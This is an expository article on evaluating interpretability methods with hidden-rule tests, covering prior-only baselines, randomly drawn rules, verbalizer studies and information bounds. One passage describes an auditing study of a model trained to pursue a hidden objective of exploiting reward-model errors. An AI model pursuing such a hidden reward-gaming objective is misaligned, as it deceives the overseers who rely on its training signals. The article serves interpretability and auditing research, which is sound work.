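# Randomly generated hidden rules in tests of interpretability methods

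## Background: hidden-rule tests and the problem of the good guess

A hidden-rule test checks whether a method of studying neural networks works. Researchers choose a rule that assigns an output to every input, train a network to follow it, and keep the rule secret. They then ask analysts, who may be people or AI systems, to recover the rule from the network. Since the researchers chose the rule, they can mark the answers right or wrong.

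Such tests belong to interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. The field exists because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. An interpretability method is useful if it helps analysts learn something about the network that they could not have worked out without it. A hidden-rule test can fail to measure this, because if a rule comes naturally to the test's designers, analysts may be able to guess it without learning anything from the network.

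### Microscope AI and the missing answer key

Part of the interest in these tests comes from a proposal called microscope AI, which is to train a model on data about some part of the world and, instead of deploying it, study its internals to learn about that part of the world. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) describes the idea, drawing on long exchanges with Olah, an interpretability researcher then at OpenAI. Most people who thought about advanced AI expected developers to build agents, systems that act in the world on their own, and Olah wanted to keep open a path that avoided the dangers of building them. In Hubinger's example, the ordinary Google Translate gives users translations, while a microscope version would give them the knowledge of language in the translation model. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*,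 use the term for any attempt to discover knowledge by interpreting a trained network. One of their examples is a project that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, and taught them to grandmasters. AMIR Lab's *AI as biology's digital microscope* describes work at Georgia Tech that traces the computations inside protein models to find the sites and motifs on which a protein's function depends.

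When analysts apply an interpretability method to a real model, they have no answer key to check their findings against. Suppose an analyst reports that a protein model makes its predictions by tracking a certain motif. The analyst may have misread the model, or may have read it correctly when the model itself relies on something that does not hold in nature. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that a model may compute its outputs in a way that differs from the process that generated its training data, so a mechanism found inside it is only a hypothesis about the world until experiments or new data support it. Such checks can be slow, and confirming a hypothesis does not show where it came from. A biologist who reports a familiar motif may have found it in the model or remembered it from a textbook.

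Sharkey and colleagues warn that researchers often struggle to tell a faithful explanation of a network from a merely plausible one, and they cite "interpretability illusions", convincing accounts of a model that later proved false. Hidden-rule tests isolate this problem. Because the designers made up the rule, they know what the correct outputs depend on and can check whether the analyst is right without running an experiment on the world.

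### How a hidden-rule test runs

Olah's team at OpenAI played a version of this test, which Hubinger calls the "auditing game". One researcher modifies a network, for example so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher has to work out what changed, using interpretability tools and without looking at the cases the network gets wrong. More recent tests use the same design on a larger scale.

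The designers first choose a hidden rule exact enough to give one correct output for any input. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), a testbed of 720 networks, uses everyday decisions such as whether to buy a car or watch a film. Each decision has ten named fields, and a small decision tree (a branching series of questions about the fields) determines the answer.

Once they have a rule, the designers generate a large number of inputs, here cars with a brand, a price, a color and so on, and use the rule to label each one "yes" or "no". They then train a network on the labeled examples. Zhong and colleagues further trained a small language model, Google's Gemma 2, on 100,000 examples for each rule, worded in about a thousand different ways so that the network could not rely on the phrasing. Writing the rule into the model's prompt would have been easier, but a method could then have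 succeeded by reading the prompt. They wanted to test whether a method could find what training had put into the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Training does not always succeed, so the designers also have to confirm that the network follows the rule before they test methods on it.

Designers who train a network on a known rule know how it should behave, but not how it computes its answers. Many different computations could produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and Zhong and colleagues do not claim that their models encode the rules as explicit decision trees. To know the mechanism as well, designers can compile a simple program directly into a network's weights, as Sharkey and colleagues describe, so that the network carries out known steps. Such a network is somewhat less realistic because ordinary training did not produce its weights.

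The analysts then get black-box or white-box access to a network. With black-box access, an analyst sees only the network's inputs and outputs. With white-box access, the analyst also sees its weights and its activations, the values that its internal units take as it processes an input. Most interpretability methods need white-box access, and it should be possible to show that this access helped. Even with black-box access, an analyst can ask a language model to explain its decisions. To include this in their tests, Zhong and colleagues trained some networks to give the true reason for each answer, some to give a false one, and some to give none.

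Keeping the analysts ignorant of the rule takes some care. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one team at the AI company trained a language model behind an information barrier and gave it to four other teams, who did not know how it had been trained. The first team hid an objective rather than a rule about inputs. The model aimed to get high scores from its reward model, the AI judge whose ratings guide a chatbot's training, by exploiting errors it had learned such judges make. The four teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data.

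At the end, the designers score the analysts' work. They can ask the analysts to predict the network's answers. In *Pando*, an analyst sees the network's answers on 10 inputs, with or without the output of one interpretability tool on those inputs, and predicts its answers on 90 others. The designers can also ask which fields matter and compare the list with the fields in the rule. Anthropic had the team that trained the model grade written reports on whether they identified the objective and listed all 52 errors that the model had learned about.

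### A guess that looks like a discovery

In an invented example, a network reads ten facts about a used car (price, mileage, year, brand, color, drivetrain, interior, number of seats, horsepower and fuel economy) and says whether to buy it. The designers want a sensible rule, so they train the network to approve any car that costs less than $35,000 and has fewer than 80,000 miles on it. An analyst is told that the network approves car purchases, sees the list of ten fields, and is asked which ones decide the answer. The analyst says price and mileage, because most buyers of used cars ask about those first. This is correct, although the analyst has not opened the network or watched it judge any cars.

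Ten fields make 45 possible pairs, so a designer who assumes that analysts pick blindly would put the chance of this answer at 1 in 45 and conclude that it must have come from the network. Asking analysts for predictions does not solve the problem either. Suppose that prices are spread evenly from $5,000 to $45,000 and mileages from 0 to 120,000, independently of each other, so that the hidden rule approves half of all cars. An analyst who guesses, again from common sense, that the cut-offs are $30,000 and 100,000 miles has both numbers wrong. The guessed rule still agrees with the network on about 81 percent of cars, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

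The analyst now trains probes, small classifiers that each look for a chosen concept in the network's activations. Probes for price and mileage both work, so the analyst reports those two fields with more confidence. But a probe for color might well have worked too, because a network that has just read a car's color can carry that information in its activations whether or not the decision depends on it. Sharkey and colleagues point out that researchers can only probe for concepts they have already thought of, and that a successful probe does not establish that the network uses the concept. Here the probes added nothing to what the analyst already believed. The designers still find that the report matches the hidden rule and record a success for probing. Their answer key contains the rule but no record of how the analyst arrived at it, so they credit the method for the analyst's common sense.

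Adding a comparison group solves only part of the problem. If analysts with the probes and analysts without them both name price and mileage, the designers will not credit the probes for an easy guess. But a better method would also only match the group without a tool, so the test would not show that it was useful.

An analyst's prior is what the analyst expects of the rule before seeing any evidence from the network. The prior-only score is the score an analyst gets from the task description alone, with no observations and no access to the network. In the invented example, it is full marks for naming the fields and 81 percent for predicting the decisions. A test with a high prior-only score mostly rewards analysts for finding what they expected. This is a particular problem for microscope AI, because part of the appeal of deep networks is that they can pick out patterns nobody thought to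 look for. Sharkey and colleagues name the influence of human priors among the weaknesses of older ways of finding knowledge in data.

### Analysts made of text

A language model used in place of a human analyst also has a prior. Language models learn from text that includes car reviews, buyers' guides and published research on interpretability, and a list of field names is enough to trigger those associations. The instructions can add to the prior. Zhong and colleagues had one language model, GPT-5.1, read the evidence and write down a rule, which a second model then applied to the remaining inputs. The prompt asked for the rule in as few words as possible and told the model to use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest adequate explanation. That advice is reasonable in a testbed where the rules are short, but it still gives the analyst an expectation before it sees the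 evidence.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) documents the problem for automated systems that carry out interpretability research. The evaluation compared explanations from two such systems, both built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with explanations that human researchers had already published. A match could mean that the system had redone the research or that the model had been trained on the published paper. On some tasks where the model did not mention knowing the paper, it could often infer a plausible answer close to the published one without running experiments, because there were few reasonable hypotheses.

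A test designer can prevent answers from memory by using a rule that nobody has published, but preventing guesses takes a different precaution. No paper contains the network with the rule about price and mileage, yet a language model would guess that rule as easily as a person would.

### Drawing the rule at random

One remedy is for designers to draw the hidden rule at random instead of choosing one that seems reasonable to them. They first define a rule family, the set of possible hidden rules. For the car network, the family might contain every rule that picks two of the ten fields and sets a condition on each. They then write a generator, a program that draws a rule from the family with fixed probabilities and filters out unsuitable ones, such as rules that approve nearly every car. Each rule the generator produces is called a draw. If the generator treats all fields alike, color and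 number of seats will come up as often as price and mileage, so knowing what car buyers care about no longer helps. *Pando* takes this approach with its decision trees. Some designers go further and draw a lookup table, a list of inputs and their outputs whose entries need not be related to each other.

An analyst can still have a prior over randomly drawn rules, for example by knowing that the generator always uses two fields or that it discards lopsided rules. But the designers set the probabilities themselves, so they can calculate how much this knowledge helps. They cannot do that for rules they have merely tried to make strange. Anthropic, for example, invented 52 reward-model errors, one of which is that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate even when the dish is an omelette. An analyst seems unlikely to guess that one, but nobody can calculate how unlikely,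 and analysts who know the field may have a fair idea of the sort of flaw its researchers like to plant.

An altered rule falls between a familiar rule and a random one. The designers start from a familiar rule and change its form so that the original version gives wrong answers. For example, the car network might approve cheap cars only when they have done *more* than 80,000 miles. Papers often call such rules "counterfactual". An analyst who relies on common sense will get many of the decisions wrong, although the rule still uses the fields that anybody would name first.

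A randomly drawn rule may be unlike anything worth extracting. The goal of microscope AI is to extract structured knowledge, in which a short description covers many cases, as a scientific law does. A method that recovers arbitrary rules from a network might do much better or much worse on such knowledge.

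## Measuring what analysts score without the network

To measure how well an analyst can score by guessing on any rule, random or not, designers can give the same analyst the test twice. In the first run, the analyst has only the task description, and the result is the prior-only score. In the second, the analyst also has access to the network. The difference between the two scores is how much that access added.

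The importance of a gain depends on how much room the prior-only score left for improvement. In the car example, an analyst who guesses 81 percent of the decisions correctly and reaches 90 percent with a tool has gained 9 points out of a possible 19. If the prior-only score had been 50 percent, the same 90 percent would be a gain of 40 points out of 50. Reporting only the final score makes these results look equal, although the first analyst achieved less than half of the possible gain and the second achieved four fifths. Designers can report this share directly as (score − prior-only score) / (maximum − prior-only score). The share becomes unstable when the prior-only score is close to the maximum, because one or two lucky answers can then change it a lot.

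The two runs should differ only in access to the network, with the same instructions, answer format and number of attempts in both. The same language model can do both runs because it doesn't remember the first, but human analysts need to be split into two groups. It also helps to add a third run, as in *Pando*, where the analyst sees some of the network's answers but has no interpretability tool. Without it, a method that looks inside the network may get credit for what the analyst could have learned from the outputs alone.

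### When one model describes another

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, ran this kind of comparison on two methods that use one language model, the verbalizer, to put the activations of another, the target, into words. Patchscopes takes a single activation from the target and inserts it into the verbalizer, one layer at a time. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) gives the verbalizer activations for the whole text and trains it beforehand to answer questions about them. In the main experiments, the target and the verbalizer were both versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

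Earlier papers had evaluated LIT and Patchscopes on factual questions. For example, the target reads a text that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the target's activations. Li and colleagues gave the text and the question to an ordinary copy of the verbalizer, without the activations. This is close to a prior-only run, since anyone who extracts activations already has the text that produced them. Over six kinds of question, the text-only model averaged 64 percent, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes averaged 38 percent. With Ministral, a model from Mistral, the text-only score was 68 percent, compared with 61 for LIT and 27 for Patchscopes.

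LIT got its answers from activations, and a further experiment suggests that it was recovering the original text from them. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and it did so almost word for word when it had the activations for every word. An ordinary model that answered from the reconstructed text matched LIT on most kinds of question (82 percent against 79 on currencies, for example). A verbalizer could therefore do well by recovering the text and answering from its own general knowledge, in which case researchers would learn nothing about the target model despite the verbalizer's white-box access.

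The researchers built a dataset called PersonaQA to test for knowledge that only the target had. It describes 72 invented people, each with a country of origin and a favorite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They trained the target on 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, then had it read only the words "My name is" and the name. The verbalizer, which had not seen the biographies, had to supply the person's attributes, so the hidden rule was in effect a lookup table from names to attributes.

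The table had three versions. In the first, the attributes suited the name, so Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. The second shuffled the attributes among the people, so Aziz came from France and liked skiing. Everything in the third was invented, including a Gravos Brixuna from Veloria whose sport was zephyrball. The scores for country of origin were as follows.

| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
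|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Shuffled attributes | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Invented attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the first version, LIT scored twice as high as the text-only model, which would have looked like a success if Li and colleagues had stopped there. The gap was larger with Ministral, where LIT named every country correctly and the text-only model named 3 percent, but LIT with Ministral scored 1 percent on the shuffled version. Subtracting the text-only score from LIT's score on the first version would have attributed 97 points to the activations.

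The text-only scores were too low because an answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the ordinary models often ran past that limit or declined to answer. LIT had learned to answer briefly, so the baseline did not measure what the verbalizer itself could guess. The shuffled version avoids this problem because the trained verbalizer takes the test in the same format both times, and only the usefulness of its guesses changes.

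Li and colleagues also checked where the wrong answers came from. They took the verbalizer's answers about the target trained on shuffled attributes and scored them against the original, unshuffled attributes. LIT's score for countries rose from 3 percent to 94 percent. For example, when the target had learned that Aziz came from France, the verbalizer still answered Pakistan. In another experiment, they trained the verbalizer on invented facts that the target had never learned. A faithful description of the target would have scored zero, but LIT got 45 percent of the favorite foods "right" and Patchscopes got 50 percent of the board games, because the verbalizer had learned those answers from the experimenters' training data.

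Two results on the shuffled version seem to contradict this. Patchscopes named the favorite sport 24 percent of the time and the favorite board game 27 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent and 0 percent for the text-only model, and both differences were statistically significant. But Patchscopes inserts each activation into all 32 layers of the verbalizer, which produces 32 answers, and the question counts as solved if any of them is correct. The number of well-known sports and board games is also limited. If twenty sports were equally common in the data and the verbalizer named five different ones, it would be right a quarter of the time even if it got no information from the activations.

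So the researchers gave a text-only model 32 attempts as well. It scored 19 percent on both sport and board games and, like Patchscopes, close to zero on food and drink, which has many more possible answers. Patchscopes still had a small lead, which Li and colleagues attribute to the text-only model's wordiness. The lead is no larger than the variation in Patchscopes' own scores. When the researchers ran their Patchscopes code in a different order on the earlier factual questions, its average rose from 38 to 49 percent.

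The zeros on the invented version are harder to interpret. When prompted directly, the target recalled 86 percent of the countries and 50 percent of the board games. But it may not retrieve a person's favorite game when it reads only the person's name, in which case the activations did not contain the answer. Or the activations may have contained it, but the verbalizer could not produce a word that was not in its training data. A prior-only score of zero shows that guessing does not work, but to interpret a method's own zero, designers also need to know how much a perfect method could have found.

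Later verbalizers have done better on the shuffled test. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalizers on about a million examples of varied tasks, such as predicting the words before or after a given activation. The original PersonaQA was not public, so they rebuilt the shuffled version with 100 people. Their verbalizers identified about 14 percent of the attributes in three models with downloadable weights and 35 percent in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. Each answer, such as a particular board game, often belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, so a blind guess would be right roughly 3 to 5 percent of the time. An untrained verbalizer reading the same activations from the downloadable models also scored about 5 percent. The trained verbalizers do seem to read some of what training put into the targets, but not much. The targets themselves could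 answer more than 80 percent of such questions, so the verbalizers for the downloadable models closed a little over a tenth of the gap between guessing and the targets' own accuracy.

Even that ceiling is uncertain. Karvonen and colleagues found that the same targets dropped to about 55 percent, close to chance, on yes-or-no questions such as whether Maria Silva's favorite sport is hockey. Because accuracy depends so heavily on the form of the question, the knowledge may be only partly present in the activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also includes PersonaQA in its tests, along with a separate check of whether a verbalizer relies on information specific to the activations or on surface patterns in the text.

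Designers who have trained many networks can measure guessing while the analyst still has a network to study. They score the analyst's answer about one network against the rules of the others. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a check of this kind on a set of models, each trained around a different word. It counts how often the descriptions of one model mention the other models' words. These false hits were rare except for two generic words, "book" and "song". Among models built on Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40 percent of the descriptions of models trained around some other word. This explains why the method had seemed to work so much better on those two words than on most others. The check takes almost no extra work, because the designers already have all the answers, and it keeps the analyst's instructions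 and tools the same.

### Laws that the analyst remembers

In PersonaQA, the prior consists of associations between names and countries. A language model has a stronger prior about scientific laws because it was trained on textbooks. *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this prior helps. In this benchmark, a simulator rather than a trained network applies a law, and an AI agent has to recover the law from the simulator's inputs and outputs, like an analyst with black-box access.

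SciGame has 20 historical laws, including the pendulum, Ohm's law and radioactive decay. It also has 24 relations from papers that appeared between April 30 and September 15, 2026, after the reported knowledge cutoffs of the models tested. Each law comes in its original form and in an altered form. The agent attempts each under three protocols. With "Prior-only", it gets the task description and no observations. With "Fixed", it also gets the results of experiments that the designers selected, four in the main results. With "Adaptive", it chooses its own experiments and stops once it is confident enough. Every attempt starts with an empty history.

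There are also two kinds of task. In "Discovery" the agent has to write the formula from scratch. In "Identification" it receives a formula that combines the original and altered laws, and only has to work out the setting of a switch that selects one of them. The strict standard of success requires the exact formula, while a weaker standard accepts any formula whose predictions on new inputs fall within a set tolerance. The table gives the average success of the nine models tested under the strict standard.

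| Task | Original law, no observations | Original law, four observations | Altered law, no observations | Altered law, four observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, write the formula | 30.0% | 52.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Historical, find the switch | 78.7% | 83.0% | 3.9% | 58.9% |
| Recent, write the formula | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.0% | 8.6% |
| Recent, find the switch | 19.0% | 42.1% | 4.3% | 33.2% |

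(Zhao and colleagues put the 52.4 percent at 58.6 in their discussion, but the results they list for the individual models average 52.4.)

A benchmark made up only of original historical laws would have made the agents look better than they were. They would have scored 83 percent on the switch task, but an agent could have scored 79 percent by ignoring the experiments and picking the formula it recognized. On the altered laws, before the agents saw the observations, the same habit led them to the wrong setting almost every time.

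When the agents had to write the formula themselves, four observations added 22 points to the prior-only score of 30. Memory probably contributed to this gain along with the evidence. For example, an agent may remember that a radioactive sample decays exponentially and still need measurements to find this sample's half-life. Four observations would hardly have been enough if it had not known what kind of formula to look for. Subtracting the prior-only score removes the cases where prior knowledge was sufficient by itself, but not those where the agent needed both prior knowledge and observations.

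The difference can even be negative. On original historical laws, three of the nine models found the exact formula less often when they ran their own experiments (the Adaptive protocol) than when they had no evidence (Prior-only). Qwen3.6 Plus fell from 13.3 percent to zero. Part of such a fall may reflect trouble with the Adaptive procedure, because SciGame counts an attempt as a failure if the agent breaks the rules about when to stop experimenting.

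Scores also depend heavily on how the designers mark the answers. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra grade the agents' written explanations on a scale from 0 to 1. With no observations, the same model averaged 0.576 for its own explanations of altered versions of the recent laws, although none of its formulas predicted the results within tolerance. Someone who has only read the task description can still suggest which quantities should rise and fall together, and a grader may reward that. Designers who mark written reports, as Anthropic did in its auditing game, would benefit from having the same grader mark reports from analysts who never saw the network.

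### Whether memory or complexity explains the fall

With four observations, agents find the exact formula 52.4 percent of the time for the original historical laws and never for the altered versions. Zhao and colleagues conclude that familiar priors hold the agents back. But the altered laws are also more complicated. An ordinary pendulum's period depends on its length but not on the mass of its bob. In the altered version, the mass matters, another exponent changes, and length and mass interact, so even an agent with no memory of physics might find that law harder.

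The switch task removes most of this difficulty because it shows the agent both formulas. The strongest models had no trouble giving up the familiar law. With four observations, GPT-5.5 identified 95 percent of the historical laws in both versions, and GPT-6 Astra did slightly better on the altered ones (88.3 percent against 81.7). Several weaker models seemed to stick with the law they knew. DeepSeek-V4 Flash dropped from 91.7 percent on the historical versions to 48.3 on the altered ones, and GPT-5.6 Luna dropped from 90 to 40. Some of the errors may still have come from arithmetic with the longer formula.

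The recent laws offer a second check, because their papers appeared after every model's reported cutoff. Every model's prior-only score for writing the exact formula was zero, so remembering the originals could not have helped. Yet success with four observations fell by about half, from 17.0 percent to 8.6 percent, when Zhao and colleagues altered the laws. One original law is a straight line relating pressure to the temperature at which a mineral deep in the Earth changes its structure, and the altered version is a curve. Agents probably expect simple formulas whether or not they have seen a particular one. That expectation is also a prior, but it differs from remembering a known law such as Galileo's.

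More evidence also helped. On altered recent laws, GPT-6 Astra's success rate by the weaker standard rose from 41.7 percent with four observations to 65.3 percent with eight. On altered historical laws, when it could choose its own experiments, it predicted new results within tolerance in 95 percent of attempts but found the exact formula in only 1.7 percent. An agent that kept using the textbook law could not have made those predictions. Zhao and colleagues observe that the strongest models tend to fit the data with polynomials, which can match a curve closely without having the same form as the underlying law.

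Most of the fall to zero therefore seems to come from the length of the altered formulas and the strictness of the standard, while memory seems to have lowered scores mainly among the weaker models. This reading is tentative because each condition had only three attempts, and the two collections use different kinds of alteration, so their figures are not strictly comparable. A cleaner test would pair each familiar law with an unfamiliar one that has the same length and number of constants to find.

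PhysGym, a 2025 testbed by Yimeng Chen and colleagues, addresses the problem by keeping each physical law as it is and withholding some of the context that would help an agent recognize it. The formula stays the same, so a lower score with less context cannot be due to a harder formula. Its weakness is that withholding context also removes legitimate clues. An agent that does not know which input is a mass and which is a length cannot use units to rule out impossible formulas, as a scientist studying a new phenomenon normally could. The same approach would work for the car network. The designers could call the fields A to J in the training data and in the description, keep the rule about price and mileage, and measure how much less often analysts succeed without the original names.

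### What people bring to the test

A prior can mislead analysts even when the prior-only score is low. The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated this in 1960 with a game in which participants had to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. He told them that 2, 4, 6 followed the rule, and they could propose other sets and learn whether those did too. The rule was only that the numbers increase. Many participants assumed something narrower, such as even numbers going up by two, and proposed sets like 8, 10, 12 that fitted their guess, and each "yes" made them more confident. According to *Numberwang*, a pilot study that later gave a similar game to language models, only about 20 percent of Wason's participants solved it.

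Hardly anyone would have found this rule from the description and the first example alone, so a prior-only run would have given a score near zero. Participants still chose their tests based on their expectations, which limited what they could learn. Wason's example contributed to those expectations by suggesting a narrower rule than the real one. Designers of such a game therefore have to score participants on cases such as 1, 2, 3, where the obvious guess and the actual rule give different answers. If they asked only about sets like 10, 12, 14, everyone who thought the rule required even numbers would get full marks.

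*Numberwang* gave 11 language models from late 2024 ten number rules each, with three starting examples and up to 19 rounds of testing per rule. On average the models found 11 percent of the rules, and the best, Claude 3.6 Sonnet, found four of the ten. Current models are far better, but the way these failed is still relevant. Despite repeated instructions, they did not consistently try to disprove their own hypotheses, and sometimes success depended on whether one of their first guesses happened to be close to the true rule. They also did better than the researchers expected on an arbitrary variant of the hailstone sequence, a well-known puzzle in which each number determines the next. The researchers suspected that descriptions of the original puzzle in the training data had helped, which would mean that altering a known rule can still leave the analyst a useful starting point.

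In 2022, before most of the current testbeds existed, Julius Adebayo and colleagues examined the role of prior knowledge in interpretability. They trained image classifiers to rely on artifacts planted in the training pictures, then tested whether common explanation methods would reveal this to a user who did not know what the artifact was. The methods were largely ineffective, especially when the artifact was hard to see, like a blurred background. Some methods also pointed to an artifact when the network did not rely on one, and a user who already suspected that artifact would have taken the result as confirmation.

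## Calculating what a random draw guarantees

If a generator draws the hidden rule at random, designers can calculate, before training anything, the maximum probability that any analyst will guess it.

### Counting rules and answers

Suppose a generator draws a rule uniformly at random from a family of N distinct rules. An analyst who guesses the rule without seeing the network has a 1/N chance of being right, whichever rule they name.

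If the analyst asks the network m yes-or-no questions, there are 2^m possible sequences of answers. An analyst who follows a fixed procedure names one rule for each sequence, so the procedure can name at most 2^m different rules. The analyst fails if the drawn rule is not among them, so the chance of naming the exact rule is at most 2^m/N. This bound still holds if the analyst chooses each question based on earlier answers, because there are still only 2^m sequences. It also holds if the analyst makes random choices, because a randomized procedure is a mixture of fixed procedures, and the bound applies to each of them.

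For example, a network might read ten yes-or-no fields and follow a rule that depends on exactly three of them. There are 120 ways to choose three fields from ten. Three fields have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns yes or no to each, which makes 2^8 = 256 rules. Of these, 38 ignore at least one of the three fields (a rule that always gives yes ignores all of them), so 218 remain. The family therefore has 120 × 218 = 26,160 rules, and identifying one takes about 14.7 bits of information. With ten yes-or-no answers, an analyst can name the exact rule at most 1,024 times in 26,160, or 3.9 percent of the time. With fourteen answers the maximum is 63 percent, and being certain of the rule requires at least fifteen.

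Designers can use the same count to calculate the minimum information an interpretability tool contributed. Suppose analysts who have ten answers and a tool's output name the exact rule for half of the networks. Their procedure must be able to name at least 13,080 different rules. Ten answers distinguish only 1,024 cases, so the tool's output must have distinguished at least 13 possibilities within each case. That is about 3.7 bits, which the analysts cannot have supplied from general knowledge.

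### Why partial credit can still be high

The 3.9 percent ceiling applies only to naming the exact rule. Most tests also give credit for partly correct answers, and those scores can be much higher. An analyst who identifies the three fields and gets seven of the eight combinations right has the wrong rule, but that rule matches the network on 87.5 percent of inputs.

Suppose an analyst knows which three fields matter and sees the network's answers on ten random inputs. On average, those inputs cover about 74 percent of the eight combinations. If the analyst guesses the rest by tossing a coin, they will predict about 87 percent of new inputs correctly but get the complete rule right only about 28 percent of the time.

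In a fully random table, the generator tosses a separate coin for each of the 1,024 inputs that ten yes-or-no fields allow. An analyst who knows ten rows still has a 50 percent chance of guessing any one of the other 1,014 correctly, whatever the method, because the rows share no pattern that a shorter description could capture. A three-field rule repeats the same eight outputs across the table, so one answer gives the output for 128 rows.

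The choice of score matters because an analyst who has seen nothing can still be right most of the time if most answers are the same. In the three-field family, blind predictions are right exactly half the time, because for every rule the family also contains its opposite. But in a family whose rules approve only one combination in eight, always answering "no" would score 87.5 percent. To avoid this, Zhong and colleagues kept the share of "yes" answers in their decision trees between 40 and 60 percent. A baseline that repeated the more common answer among the ten it had seen scored 48 percent.

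Lists of fields are easier to exploit. Zhong and colleagues score them with F1, which combines precision (the share of the named fields that are in the rule) and recall (the share of the rule's fields that the analyst named). For a three-field rule, naming three of the ten fields at random scores 30 percent on average, but naming all ten scores 46 percent. On their four-field rules, an analyst with ten answers and no tool scored 34 percent, and the best tool raised this to 57 percent, which is also the score for listing all ten fields without looking at anything. The tool did help, because about four in five of the fields named with it were correct, but F1 alone would not distinguish the analyst who used it from one who had learned nothing. Designers should therefore work out the best blind answer for every score they report.

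Zhong and colleagues prove a different kind of limit for predictions. Let I be the information a tool's output carries about the network's next answer, beyond what the analyst already has from earlier answers and the network's own explanations. The tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2), with I measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A gain of five percentage points therefore requires at least 0.005 nats per prediction. This is very little information, so a modest rise in accuracy does not imply that the tool has revealed much of the rule. Designers can calculate N from the rule family alone, but not I, because I depends on the tool.

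### Why a random draw works against every analyst

A test can be treated as a game in which the designers choose a rule and the analyst chooses a strategy. If the designers always use the same rule, however odd, an analyst who always names that rule succeeds every time. If they draw uniformly from N rules, every blind strategy succeeds with probability 1/N. The analyst can also guarantee a success probability of 1/N, whatever the designers do, by guessing uniformly at random among the N rules. Neither side can guarantee itself a better result.

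In 1977 the computer scientist Andrew Yao proved a general result of this kind, now called Yao's minimax principle. For hidden rules, it means that the best score a randomized strategy can guarantee on its worst rule equals the best average score a fixed strategy can get when the rules come from the hardest distribution. A test designer therefore only needs to study fixed strategies against one known distribution. If none of them averages more than 3.9 percent, then no analyst, even one who chooses a strategy at random, can guarantee more than 3.9 percent on every rule in the family. The principle applies to one score at a time, though, and a distribution that makes the exact rule hard to name may still make the right fields easy to list.

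The guarantee also holds only on average over draws. If the generator for the car network picks two of the ten fields, it will pick price and mileage about once in 45 draws, and an analyst who guesses by common sense will then be right. If the designers discard that draw because it looks too natural, they are choosing by hand again, and an analyst who suspects this can rule out price and mileage.

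### The generator becomes the prior

The bound 2^m/N assumes that all N rules are equally likely. If they are not, the best blind guess is the most likely rule, and the bound after m answers is the combined probability of the 2^m most likely rules. Generators often produce unequal probabilities even when every step looks fair.

A simpler generator for the ten-field networks picks three fields at random and tosses a coin for each of the eight combinations, without checking whether the resulting rule uses all three fields. The rule "always yes" can come from any of the 120 sets of fields, so it turns up on average once in 256 draws, while a particular rule that uses three fields turns up once in 30,720. An analyst who guesses "always yes" without looking at the network is therefore 120 times as likely to be right as one who guesses a particular three-field rule. The ceiling on exact recovery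 after ten answers rises from 3.9 percent to 16.6 percent. Most of that 16.6 percent comes from the 472 rules that use fewer than three fields, which the generator produces far too often. Redrawing whenever a rule ignores one of its fields makes all 26,160 remaining rules equally likely again.

Designers should assume that analysts know the generator, as cryptographers assume that an attacker knows how a cipher works. Many designers publish their code, and an analyst that is a language model may have trained on it. Analysts can also infer a lot about the generator from earlier rounds of the same test. *Pando* sets numeric cut-offs at the median to keep its decision trees balanced. Prices are spread evenly from $5,000 to $100,000, so an analyst who knows the generator and finds that price matters can guess a cut-off near $52,500.

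Designers can measure how much this knowledge helps by running a baseline program that uses all of it. The program lists every rule in the family with its probability and removes those that contradict the answers the analyst has seen. It then predicts each new answer by a vote of the remaining rules, weighted by probability. No analyst with the same answers and no other access to the network can do better on average. A computer can check 26,160 rules almost instantly, and for larger families the program can use a large random sample of rules, as Zhong and colleagues do with their trees. If analysts with an interpretability tool do not beat this program, they have not shown that they learned anything from the tool.

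An analyst can also come to fit a generator without anyone intending it. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spend about 25 hours improving an automated analyst, trying 78 versions. Some of the improvements came from better attribution scores, which estimate how much each field affects the network's answer. Others suited the way the trees were drawn. One version tried single-field rules first, and another told the analyst to start with one or two fields and add more only if needed. This advice works well in *Pando* because half of its trees use only one or two fields. The final analyst also did slightly better on film and policy decisions, which it had not seen during development. But those trees come from the same generator, so this check cannot separate skill at reading networks from an expectation of small trees.

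### Patterns that nobody planted

A baseline built from the generator's rules covers what designers know about their own test, but they may miss strong patterns that can arise even when the generator makes every choice at random. The best-documented case comes from causal discovery, which tries to work out from data which variables cause which. The true causes are rarely known for real data, so researchers test their methods on simulations. They draw a random graph of causes and effects, give each link a random strength, generate data from the graph and check whether the method recovers it. This is a hidden-rule test in which the method examines a dataset instead of a network.

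Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that the variances in many of these simulations revealed the causal order. If A causes B, then B equals w times A plus some noise, where w is the strength of the link. The variance of B is then w² times the variance of A, plus the variance of the noise, so B must vary more than A whenever w is larger than 1 in size. Researchers commonly drew w between 0.5 and 2 in size, with either sign, so this happened for at least two thirds of the links. The noise added more variance at every step, and effects far down a chain had the most variance.

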